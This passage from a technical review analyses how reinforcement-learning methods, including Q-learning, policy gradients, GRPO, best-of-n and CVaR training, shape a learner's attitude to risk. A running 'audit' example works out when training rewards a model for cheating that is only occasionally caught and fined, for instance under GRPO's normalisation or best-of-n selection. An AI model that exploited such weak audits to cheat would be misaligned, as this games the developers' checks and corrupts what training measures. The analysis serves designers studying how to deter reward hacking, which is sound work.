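*Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) reports simulations that relax the theorem's conditions, with 100 runs of each. The agent still took the riskless option most of the time when the risky rewards were skewed, and when the options' shared average was 0.5 instead of 0. When no good option was riskless, the agent had three options with rewards spread evenly over ranges of ±0.25, ±0.5 and ±1. It chose the narrowest range most often and the widest least often, but it didn't settle on one.

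The bias can also reduce the agent's reward. In one simulation, the risky option gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, averaging 0.1, while the safe option gave 0. An ε-greedy agent eventually learns to take the better option, but after 1,000 rounds this one was still taking the safe option more than half the time. Slow recovery is expected because with ε = 1/t the agent makes only seven or eight random choices in the first 1,000 rounds. Those choices were split among three options, including one that always gave −1, so an agent with a low early estimate of the risky option would try it again only two or three times.

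The reweighting correction was fragile. It worked for two options when ε shrank slowly, roughly as 1/√t, but with ε = 1/t the agent favoured the safe option again. Under that faster schedule, a random toss of the coin at round 1,000 would count as about 45, more than the typical size of the whole running total. Adding a third option that always paid −1 also made the agent favour the safe option again, even with the slower schedule. Optimism was more robust to extra options, but it needed a large enough bonus. It worked with ρ = 2 but not with ρ = 0.02.

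Haupt and Narayanan are concerned about algorithms that make decisions about people and products. Lending software may reject applicants from a group with varied credit histories even if they are as likely to repay as others, and it then gets no data on whether they would have repaid. A shopping platform may have more precise data on its own products than on its rivals' products, in which case its recommendation algorithm would favour its own without anyone intending it.

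A mild version of this risk aversion may also appear in neural networks. Delétang and colleagues blamed noisy exploration for the slight risk aversion of their supposedly risk-neutral agent, but they didn't test this explanation. The hot stove effect could also have contributed. The agent's network had a memory, so it could learn about the safe and the risky arm within each game of twenty pulls. An agent that gets poor early rewards from the risky arm has little reason to return to it with only a few pulls left.

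### Training without the feedback loop

The hot stove effect occurs only when the learner sees rewards just for the options it takes and earlier rewards influence which options it takes, so training that removes either condition prevents the effect.

Some learners can see what rewards the other options would have given. Trading software, for example, can look up the returns on shares that it didn't buy, so it can correct a bad first impression. Denrell's 2007 model implies that learners take more risks when they have this information, and experiments with people support this.

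A developer can also fix the number of samples in advance. If two versions of a program each attempt the same 1,000 test tasks, a poor start by one doesn't reduce its number of attempts, and its average score is unbiased. Random checks with a fixed probability have the same property, because the chance of a check doesn't depend on earlier results. Language-model training often works similarly within a batch. The model writes, say, eight answers to a prompt, and the verifier grades all eight, so a low grade for one doesn't prevent the others from being graded. But the policy changes between batches. If an answer gets a low grade through bad luck, training can make the model less likely to write it again. The answer may then get few further grades, so the loop can return over the course of training.

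Grading rules can also create the opposite loop. If a developer regrades only the answers that received low scores, this corrects unlucky grades but leaves lucky ones in place, so answers with noisy grades are overrated. Denrell's theorem covers this case too. If his learner takes ten more samples after a bad start and only one after a good start, the expected final average is +0.141 instead of −0.141.

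## When does noise attract a learner instead?

Noise attracts a learner when it makes an option look better than it is. This can happen because the learner judges a situation by the highest of several noisy estimates, or because a rare penalty hasn't occurred yet. A policy-gradient agent can also commit to an option after a few lucky results, before it has learned much about the others. The learner doesn't have to prefer risk for any of this to happen, and more experience often reverses the attraction.

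### The highest of several estimates

Q-learning is a form of value learning for tasks with several steps. It treats an action's value as the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available afterwards. The agent doesn't know which later action is best, so it uses the highest of its current estimates. Each update moves the old estimate part of the way towards

reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

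where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the agent has tried each of them once, with normally distributed rewards that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, because it usually belongs to an action that got lucky. Researchers call this maximisation bias. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

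A textbook example by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto shows how the bias draws an agent towards noise. The agent can go left or right. Going right ends the task with a reward of 0. Going left earns nothing at first but leads to a choice among many actions, whose rewards all follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it loses 0.1 on average. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 should go left only 5% of the time, through random exploration. With Q-learning, it initially went left much more often than right. Even in the long run it went left about 5% more often than was optimal, because its fixed step size kept the estimates noisy.

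With ten actions on the left and plain averages as estimates, the highest estimate after n tries of each action is −0.1 + 1.54/√n on average. This is 0.39 after ten tries of each, and it falls below 0 only after about 240. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in examples of this kind, with k noisy actions, a standard deviation of σ and n episodes, the bias is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. This bound grows with the noise and the number of actions, and shrinks with more episodes. If the left side offered only one action, there would be no maximum to overestimate, so its noise would not attract the learner. The bias therefore draws Q-learning towards situations with many noisy choices, rather than towards noisy rewards in general.

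Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible $1 bets and the option to walk away with $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent acting on these values would never walk away. The error is so large partly because every bet leads back to the same table, so the overestimate feeds into its own target. Early errors also fade slowly. With γ = 0.95 and step sizes of 1/n, as in this test, more than half of an overestimate from the first update would remain after 100,000. Step sizes that shrank more slowly brought the values down to about $9.60, still far too high.

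*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors of any kind, not just those from random rewards, can push the maximum estimate up, even if the estimates are right on average. A neural network that approximates values imperfectly can therefore produce the same bias.

### Choosing with one estimate, valuing with another

To correct this bias, Van Hasselt splits the agent's experience at random into two sets, A and B, and estimates each action's value separately from each set. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate in A but uses B's estimate of its value. Good luck in A does not make good luck in B more likely. In Sutton and Barto's example, B's estimate of the chosen action averages −0.1, the correct value, and the bias had almost no effect on an agent trained this way. In roulette, the value estimates also converged much faster.

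However, this method can underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the estimates from set A favor the wrong one 20% of the time. B's estimate of the chosen action then averages 0.8 rather than 1. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low if there is any chance that A's estimates favor an inferior action. An agent could therefore go from overvaluing situations with noisy choices to undervaluing them. In the experiments in *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), replacing overestimation with underestimation didn't always help.

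Overestimation also persists in practice. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Double DQN, a common version of the remedy for neural networks, only partly removes the bias. It chooses actions with the current network and estimates their values with an older copy, so the two networks' estimates probably share some errors.

### Penalties that haven't happened yet

In the audit example with pF = 1, a learner may overrate cheating just because it hasn't been fined yet. When p = 0.02, the chance that a learner's first 30 cheats all go unfined and earn 1 each is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. When p = 0.2, the chance is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001.

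These learners' averages are unbiased in the usual sense, because their mean across all learners is 0, the correct value. But most of the learners overrate cheating. Among those that have been fined at least once by then, the estimates of what cheating earns average −1.2, while the rest, who are the majority, estimate that it earns 1.

This happens because the rewards are skewed, meaning extreme outcomes lie mostly on one side of the average. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 50 with probability 0.02 has the same average and variance as cheating under the rare fine, but its extreme outcome is a gain. After 30 tickets, 55% of buyers have never won, so they underrate the lottery. With a symmetric gamble such as the fair coin, learners overestimate and underestimate the average equally often if they all take the same number of samples.

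How many cheats make a small sample depends on p, the probability that a cheat is fined. A learner is more likely than not to have escaped a fine through its first 34 cheats when p = 0.02, but only through its first three when p = 0.2. As a rule of thumb, the median learner gets its first fine after about 0.7/p cheats.

### What happens when the fine arrives

For example, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 might know that honest work earns 0 and estimate the value of cheating as its average reward from cheating so far. It faces the rare fine of 50 and is first caught on its 35th cheat, about when a typical learner would be.

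| Cheats so far | Latest result | Average reward from cheating | How often the agent now cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | No fine yet | 1 | 95% of rounds |
| 35 | First fine | −0.43 | 5% of rounds |
| 50 | 15 more unchecked cheats | 0 | 50% of rounds |
| 51 | Another unchecked cheat | 0.02 | 95% of rounds |

The first 35 cheats take about 37 rounds. After the fine, the hot stove effect makes the agent cheat only when it experiments, so the next 16 cheats take about 300 rounds. The table assumes no further fine during those 16 cheats, but there is a 28% chance of one, which would prolong the avoidance.

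Under the frequent fine of 5, the cycle is much shorter. An agent caught on its fourth cheat has an average of −0.25, and a single unchecked cheat, about 20 rounds later, brings the average back to 0.

In the long run, the learner mostly avoids cheating under both fines. The earlier balancing argument for the coin applies to any gamble with an average of 0 and a finite variance, so with ε = 0.1 cheating eventually looks better than honesty only about 19% of the time. But a training run may end long before the learner reaches that rate.

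The effect of skew is easiest to see in the earlier agent that never experiments and permanently drops a gamble once its observed average falls below 0. The table shows the chance that the agent is still taking each gamble after a given number of tries. All four gambles have a true average of 0.

| Gamble | Variance | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, 1 or −1 | 1 | 25% | 8% | 2.5% |
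| Cheating, frequent mild fine | 4 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Cheating, rare severe fine | 49 | 82% | 27% | 9% |
| Lottery ticket | 49 | 2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The last two gambles have the same variance, but after ten tries the agent is about forty times as likely to still be cheating as to still be buying tickets. Variance alone makes no difference to this agent, because only the sign of the average matters. A coin that pays 7 or −7 also has a variance of 49, but the agent would abandon it at the same rate as the smaller coin.

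This also limits what we can conclude about rare fines from one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations. Their ε-greedy agent still mostly avoided the risky option when that option's rewards were skewed, but the rewards followed an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. The lottery's rewards are skewed in the same way, and this kind of skew discourages a learner from the start.

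### When a policy commits too early

A policy-gradient agent typically keeps a score for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^score (softmax). If the baseline is too low, even a poor action has a positive advantage, so taking it raises its score. The agent then takes it more often, which raises its score further.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this loop with two arms that always give rewards of 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1, so both arms had positive advantages. They used natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the action taken and so takes much larger steps for unlikely actions. With a step size of 0.5 and even odds at the start, choosing the worse arm once raises its probability from 50% to 73%. A second choice raises it to 84% and a third to 91%. Multiplying the probabilities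 along this sequence, continued indefinitely, gives a 24% chance that the agent never tries the better arm. In the paper's experiment, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, the share of runs that got stuck on the worse arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain which algorithms risk repeating one action forever. Suppose an agent happens to choose the same action every time. Under the ordinary softmax policy gradient, the probability of choosing anything else shrinks roughly as 1/t after t steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. Under natural policy gradient, that probability shrinks exponentially and its sum over all steps is finite, so the agent may never try anything else. Mei and colleagues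 suggest that this is why practical algorithms such as PPO, which they regard as based on natural policy gradient, can give very different results from different random starts. However, their proofs cover much simpler updates than PPO's.

A better baseline can prevent the problem. In the two-armed example, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 gives the worse arm a negative advantage, so choosing either arm moves the policy towards the better one. Reducing the variance of the updates isn't always enough. Chung and colleagues also tried three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Some runs settled on the 0.7 arm when the baseline minimised the variance. All 15 runs reached the best arm when the baseline was higher, even though the variance increased. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy if the baseline is the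 policy's expected reward. The group average used in language-model training estimates this expected reward.

### Does early commitment favour noise?

Neither Chung and colleagues' examples nor Mei and colleagues' proofs show a preference for variance, because each arm gave a fixed reward and the only randomness was in which arm the agent chose. The agent became stuck on whichever arm it had sampled early, and this could favor a safe arm as easily as a risky one.

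Later work allows for noisy rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary softmax policy gradient almost surely converges to the best action with any constant step size, if no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to some policies whose actions share parameters. Jia and Ouyang (2026) prove a continuous-time version in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*. They caution that convergence doesn't guarantee a small average loss when the step size is large, because a few runs may perform badly for a long time.

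These proofs exclude ties, which are the cases that would reveal a risk attitude. But Jia and Ouyang also give a formula for how far the policy moves when there are two arms, and we can apply it to a fair coin and a sure 0, with a baseline of 0. Let π be the probability of choosing the coin. The difference between the two arms' scores then has no tendency to rise or fall, and the variance of its movement in each round is proportional to

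π(1 − π)²

This equals 0.009 when the agent takes the coin 90% of the time, and 0.081 when it takes the coin 10% of the time. An agent that favours the sure reward rarely tosses the coin, but each toss changes its policy a lot, whereas an agent that favours the coin tosses it often and changes its policy very little each time. The agent therefore tends to spend longer favouring the coin. In the long run, the chance that it mostly takes the coin approaches two-thirds.

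The ordinary policy gradient can mildly favour noise where ε-greedy learning avoids it. But the long-run chance goes back to one half if the second arm is noisy too, or if the baseline differs from the sure reward.

When rewards are skewed, the order of results also matters. Suppose an agent facing the rare fine starts with a 50% probability of cheating, a step size of 0.1 and a baseline of 0. If its first cheat is caught, the reward of −49 cuts that probability to 0.7%. If it instead gets away with 30 cheats, the probability rises to about 84%, and a fine on the next cheat lowers it only to about 54%. The later fine has less effect because the update is proportional to 1 − π, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.16. The agent that was caught first now cheats only about once in 135 outputs, so it will take a long time to learn that most cheats go unpunished.

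## Which training choices build in a taste or distaste for risk?

The risk attitudes described so far came from the rewards a learner happened to sample, and they often weaken with more experience. A designer can also build a risk attitude into the training objective by averaging a curved function of the reward instead of the reward itself, and more training then strengthens that attitude. Some designers do this on purpose, while others do it by accident when they keep only the best of several attempts or add a step to stabilize training.

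### Averaging a curved function of reward

If training maximizes the average square root of the reward, a sure 50 counts as 7.07, while a fair gamble on 0 or 100 counts as 5, the same as a sure 25. The square root is concave, meaning that it flattens as rewards grow, like a risk-averse agent's utility function. Training on it therefore discourages variation in reward, while training on a function that steepens would encourage it.

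The exponential utility function from the first section works the same way. When the spread is small, its certainty equivalent is roughly

CE ≈ average − (α/2) × variance

For the coin that pays 1 or −1, with α = 0.1, the approximation gives −0.05, which is almost exactly right. For cheating under the rare fine of 50, it gives −2.45, but the true figure is −12.7. It fails there because the rare large loss dominates the exact formula, while the variance doesn't distinguish a large loss from an equally large gain.

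Some designers subtract a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, point out that the result then depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the average by 10 but the variance by 100. If the designer subtracts half the variance, an option with an average of 1 and a variance of 1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which beats a sure 0. After the rescaling, the same option scores 10 − 50 = −40 and loses to the sure 0.

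A common shortcut is to penalize the variance of the reward at each step instead of the variance of the total, but this can do worse. In one of Luo and colleagues' mazes, reaching the goal earned 20. The shortcut subtracts the squared reward times λ, the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, it subtracts 40, which can turn the goal into a penalty even on a route whose total reward never varies. Luo and colleagues propose using the Gini deviation instead, which is half the average gap between two independent draws of the total reward. It grows in proportion to the rewards rather than their squares.

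Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Training on the worst 5% ignores how good the other 95% are. The table applies these measures to cheating in the audit example, where both fines give an average of 0.

| What training maximizes | Rare, severe fine (p = 0.02, F = 50) | Frequent, mild fine (p = 0.2, F = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 0 |
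| Average − 0.05 × variance | −2.45 | −0.2 |
| Exponential certainty equivalent, α = 0.1 | −12.7 | −0.22 |
| Average − Gini deviation | −0.98 | −0.8 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −19 | −4 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | −1 | −1 |

All of the risk-averse objectives deter cheating, but they differ in how much worse they make the rare fine. Asking only for a "risk-averse" agent therefore doesn't specify how it should respond to rare penalties.

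The reward signal can also introduce curvature. A reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, gives each answer a score s, and a developer may pass that score through a function such as log(1/(1 + e^(−s))) before training on it. This function is nearly flat for high scores, so the system gains little from improving the score of an already good answer, or from exploiting the reward model's mistakes at the top of the scale. The function is also concave, so training on it makes the system risk-averse. For example, a 50/50 gamble between scores of 5 and −5 becomes worth the same as a sure −2.4.

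Reward clipping is an older case. DeepMind's first deep Q-learning agents for Atari games, in 2013 and 2015, counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, so that one set of training parameters could work for games with very different scoring. Clipping discards the size of a reward, so some later agents used gentler rescaling. In the audit example, with any fine of 2 or more, a clipped agent would receive 1 for an undetected cheat and −1 for a caught one. Cheating would average a reward of 1 − 2p, so the designer would have to check half of all outputs to deter it.

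### Dividing by the spread of a group

Language-model training has its own version of this problem. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, takes the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline, but then also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The division keeps updates at a similar size across prompts whose rewards are on different scales, but it also limits how much a single penalty can count. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) notes that a value normalized in this way over n values can't exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is about 2.5 for a group of eight. (The calculations below use the other common definition of the standard deviation, which divides by n rather than n − 1 and gives a limit of √7, or about 2.65.)

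In a group of eight answers, four cheat and four are honest. If nobody checks, each cheat earns a reward of 1 and each honest answer earns 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each cheat then gets an advantage of +1 and each honest answer gets −1. The cheats' advantages add up to +4, and a total above zero means the update makes cheating more likely. If one cheat is caught and the fine is very large, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven, including the three undetected cheats, get +0.38 each. The cheats' total is then about −1.5.

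| Cheats caught | Probability at p = 0.02 | Cheats' total, fine of 50 | Cheats' total, very large fine | Cheats' total without the division, fine of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | +4 | +4 | +2 |
| One | 7.5% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −23 |
| Two | 0.2% | −2.2 | −2.3 | −48 |
| Average over all cases | | +3.6 | +3.6 | 0 |

With the division, the average total stays at about +3.6 however large the fine, so training pushes towards cheating. Checking more often weakens this push, and with a very large fine the average total turns negative once p reaches about 0.25. Under the frequent fine of 5 at p = 0.2, the average total is +1.2. Both the rare fine and the frequent one make cheating worth 0 on average, but normalized training still encourages it, about three times as strongly under the rare fine.

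Discouraging cheating takes even more checking when cheating is rare. A single cheat among seven honest answers gets +2.65 if it escapes and −2.65 if it is caught, for any fine above 1. The update therefore encourages cheating on average unless the developer checks more than half of the outputs. At p = 0.3, cheating would spread while it was rare and decline once half the answers were cheats. These figures assume that honest answers all earn the same reward. If their rewards varied, an undetected cheat would stand out less and fewer checks would be enough.

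When the developer drops the division and only subtracts the mean, the cheats' average total becomes 2 × (1 − pF). This is 0 at pF = 1, and a larger fine makes it negative again. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, saying that subtracting the group mean does not change the objective, but what a method does with the standard deviation does. Without the division, some updates are very large, such as the −23 in the table, and training with audits has to handle these extremes.

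The division favours gambles that usually win a little and rarely lose a lot, rather than spread in general. In the same position, the lottery ticket from the previous section would get an average total of −3.6, and a fair coin against a sure 0 would get 0.

### Evidence from forecasting

This effect can appear without cheating. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. An honest forecast earns the highest reward on average. But an overconfident forecast is a gamble, like cheating when fines are rare, because it usually gains a little and sometimes loses a lot.

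Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.99. The forecast of 0.99 scores 0.21 more if the event happens and 3.0 less if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.43 less. But with only two answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The overconfident forecast therefore gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, an average of +0.6, and training makes it more likely.

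In Bereket and Leskovec's toy model, which had 20 categories of question and 99 possible forecasts, GRPO pushed forecasts to 0.01 or 0.99, depending on whether the true probability was below or above one half. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and 0.04 without it. The model picked the likelier result about equally often either way (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

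With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can go in other directions. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with large groups in effect rewards the model for the wrong probabilities. These are the true probabilities, each divided by the spread of the model's scores when that outcome occurs, then rescaled to add up to 1. If two outcomes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the second has three times the spread, the training target becomes 0.875 and 0.125. Other spreads would flatten the forecast instead. In experiments with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the top choice was right.

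Division also magnifies noise. If eight equally good answers get scores that differ by about 0.01 through error alone, division turns those differences into advantages of about 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a reward model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

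This fits the theory for tasks with a fixed right answer. In these tasks, a right answer always scores above a wrong one, so the division can't reverse their order and only changes how much each prompt counts. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that GRPO then maximizes roughly 2 × arcsin(√ρ) instead of ρ, the probability of a right answer. A one-percentage-point improvement counts about 3.6 times as much at ρ = 0.02 or ρ = 0.98 as at ρ = 0.5.

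### When only the best attempt counts

A selection rule can favor options with more variable scores, even when the scores are accurate and untransformed. Suppose an agent gets four tries and only its best score counts. An option that always scores 0.5 gives 0.5. A gamble with equal chances of scoring 0 or 1 gives 1 unless all four tries fail, so it averages 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. Even a gamble that wins 16% of the time matches the sure 0.5. An agent that picks the gamble for this reason is exploiting variance (variance exploitation), and it is correctly maximizing its expected reward under this rule.

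Best-of-n selection applies this rule to language models. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With n = 16 and scores that follow a bell curve, the best answer scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best answer from a model with a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 would therefore average 3.5, compared with 1.9 for a more reliable model with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Some of that advantage may come from grading error. If error accounts for half of the variance in scores, only half of the gain from selection is real. Q-learning similarly overestimates values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates.

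The tries also have to vary independently. If the same coin toss decided all four gambles, the best of them would average 0.5, and the agent would gain nothing from the extra tries.

Selection by maximum would work poorly with random checks. If only the best of four cheating answers counted, a fine would matter only when all four were caught, which happens about once in six million groups at p = 0.02. Cheating would be worth almost exactly 1 under either fine, so the developer would have to apply the fines outside the maximum.

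### Training for pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. It is a natural measure when a program can check the answers and the user needs only one that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability ρ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Raising ρ always raises pass@k, so the two don't conflict on a single problem with a known ρ. They conflict when the model is unsure which approach will work. Suppose a problem needs either method A or method B, with equal chances, and the model can't tell which. Using A every time gives 0.5 for both pass@1 and pass@4, because all four attempts fail together. Choosing a method at random each time keeps pass@1 at 0.5 but raises pass@4 to 0.94. Ordinary training rewards the two policies equally, while training for pass@4 rewards the varied one much more. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports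 that training for the expected best reward in a set of samples preserves diversity and leads to more solved problems.

Training for pass@k also shifts effort towards hard problems. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this training multiplies the ordinary gradient for each problem by k(1 − ρ)^(k − 1), where ρ is the model's success rate on that problem. For k = 8, this factor is 3.8 when the model solves a problem 10% of the time, and 0.06 when it solves it half the time. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the exact advantages for one version of the method, and we calculated them for eight answers and k = 4. A correct answer gets +1 if it is the only correct one in the group and +0.12 if four are correct. If five or more are correct, every answer gets 0, because any four attempts must then include a success. This version therefore doesn't reward the model for becoming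 more reliable at problems it already solves most of the time.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this by using a risk-seeking exponential utility function. Their parameter β is −α in our notation. At β = 0 training maximizes the average reward, and as β grows the objective approaches the maximum reward. With 16 answers per prompt and β = 4, the total update for a prompt with one correct answer is about twelve times as large as for a prompt with fifteen, but the easier prompt still gets some update. Under ordinary training without the division, the two updates would be equal.

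The researchers first tested the method on 100 arms with fixed rewards. The policy started out concentrated on an arm with a reward of 0.6, while the best arm gave 1. With β below 4, the policy stayed on the first arm. With β of 4 or more, it found the best arm, though very large values slowed it down. The ordinary update can even lower the best arm's probability at first, because an arm that the policy already chooses often and that has a fairly good reward gains more probability from each update. Since each arm's reward was fixed, all the spread in rewards came from the policy's own choices, and favoring spread led the policy to explore. On six mathematics benchmarks, the researchers report that the method consistently raised pass@k while keeping or improving pass@1.

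They motivate the method with evidence that ordinary training improves single attempts but leaves pass@k flat or lowers it. Training can raise both, though. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, before and after training with GRPO. Its pass@1 rose from 19% to 43%, and its pass@32 rose from 63% to 69%. Most of the gain was in reliability on single attempts, but the model also solved more problems when it had 32 tries.

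### Building in caution on purpose

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe a practical problem with risk-averse training that they call blindness to success. A standard CVaR method runs a batch of episodes and trains only on the worst few, for example the worst 20 of 400. Episodes in which the agent tries a good strategy end well, so the method discards them.

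In their test maze, the agent gained 16 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, up to 32. The short route passed a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard took away an average of 32 points. The long route avoided the guard and was the better choice for an agent judged by its worst 5% of episodes. During training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes were all spent wandering without reaching the guard or the goal. They all scored −32, so the method had no differences to learn from and the policy stopped changing. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a bigger batch doesn't solve this. If a quarter of episodes tie for the worst score, a run with batches of 400 has less than one chance in ten million of escaping within a million training steps.

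The remedy trains on all episodes at first and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also samples dangerous conditions more often, such as mazes with a guard, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. Both parts were necessary. Gradual narrowing alone produced an agent that took the short route, because early training rewarded the average, and adding guards alone left the agent as blind as before. In a driving simulation, the full method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the alternatives.

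*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to language models and makes the degree of caution adjustable. The model receives a number, such as 0.2, along with the prompt, and training improves the worst 20% of its answers to that prompt. A small added network uses the number to adjust some of the model's parameters. The researchers trained on five values of this number and tested on four others in between.

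At the 0.2 setting, the worst fifth of the adjustable model's answers averaged 8.54 on a safety benchmark where higher scores mean less harmful answers. Models trained separately for that setting reached 8.58, while one trained for the worst 90% reached only 5.57. Writing the desired setting into an untrained model's prompt gave 0.98. These results are for a model with 70 million parameters, though the researchers also ran experiments on one with 8 billion. The risk here lies in the variation among the model's own answers rather than in an uncertain world, so the results don't show how such a model would choose between a gamble and a sure reward.

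A designer can also change the agent's experience without changing its objective. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, trained agents with memory on many short tasks, a method called meta-training, and shifted the odds towards or away from the outcomes each agent valued more highly. They multiplied the probability of each outcome by e^(βV), where V is the value that the agent currently gives that outcome, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. A fair coin that pays 1 or −1 then comes up in the agent's favour 88% of the time when β = 1 and 12% of the time when β = −1.

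The agents chose between a sure reward and a draw from an urn of ten marbles, each worth −1, 0 or 1. When tested on fair draws, agents that had trained on draws biased in their favour chose the urn too often, and agents that had trained on draws biased against them mostly chose the sure reward. This held whether they could see the urn's contents or had to learn them over twenty draws. A cruder way of favouring the agent was to draw two outcomes and keep the one it valued more, just as best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of an agent's answers. This made agents too risk-seeking to be useful.

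These agents maximized average reward in the world they trained in. They expected the same luck afterwards, so their attitude to risk was as much a learned misjudgement of the odds as a preference. This kind of tilt affects rare events especially strongly. For cheating under the rare fine, a β of only −0.1 would raise the chance of a fine from 2% to 75%, and a β of 0.1 would lower it to about 0.014%. A training environment where outcomes are slightly too good or too bad can therefore greatly change how an agent responds to rare penalties, even if the designer never changes the reward. Designers can also make an agent's value estimates optimistic or pessimistic by giving good and bad surprises unequal learning rates.

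## What does learning the whole distribution of rewards add?

Most of the agents described so far store one number per action, an estimate of its average reward. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the return distribution, meaning the possible total rewards after an action and their probabilities. Under the rare fine, such an agent could learn that cheating earns 1 with probability 0.98 and −49 with probability 0.02. The average, 0, shows neither outcome. The agent's risk attitude comes from how it turns the distribution into a decision, not from learning the distribution, so the designer can choose the attitude by changing that step.

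### Two ways to store a distribution

In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) start from an equation much like the one behind Q-learning, but without the averages:

Z(x, a) has the same distribution as R(x, a) + γ × Z(X′, A′)

In this equation, called the distributional Bellman equation, Z(x, a) is the random total reward after taking action a in situation x, R is the immediate reward, and X′ and A′ are the next situation and action. Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 and then leads to the fair coin that gives 1 or −1, with γ = 0.9. The total is 2.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, while Q-learning would store only the average, 2.

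Their algorithm, C51, fixes 51 possible totals, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and trains a neural network to estimate the probability of each. A total of 1 falls halfway between two of these values, 0.8 and 1.2, so the algorithm splits its probability equally between them. It treats any total below −10 as −10 and any total above 10 as 10. This range suited the Atari games in the experiments, but it would distort the audit example. The total of −49 for being caught cheating would count as −10, so the agent would value cheating at 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78. Under the frequent fine, the loss of 4 is within the range, so the agent would correctly value cheating at 0. The agent would therefore seem to prefer rare, severe fines, but only because the range is too narrow.

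In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), Dabney, Rowland and colleagues fix the probabilities and learn the values instead. A quantile is the value that the total stays below with a given probability τ, so the median is the quantile at τ = 0.5. To learn a quantile, the algorithm raises its estimate by a step proportional to τ when the observed total is above it, and lowers it by a step proportional to 1 − τ when the total is below it. At τ = 0.1, downward steps are nine times as large as upward ones, so the estimate settles where 10% of totals lie below it.

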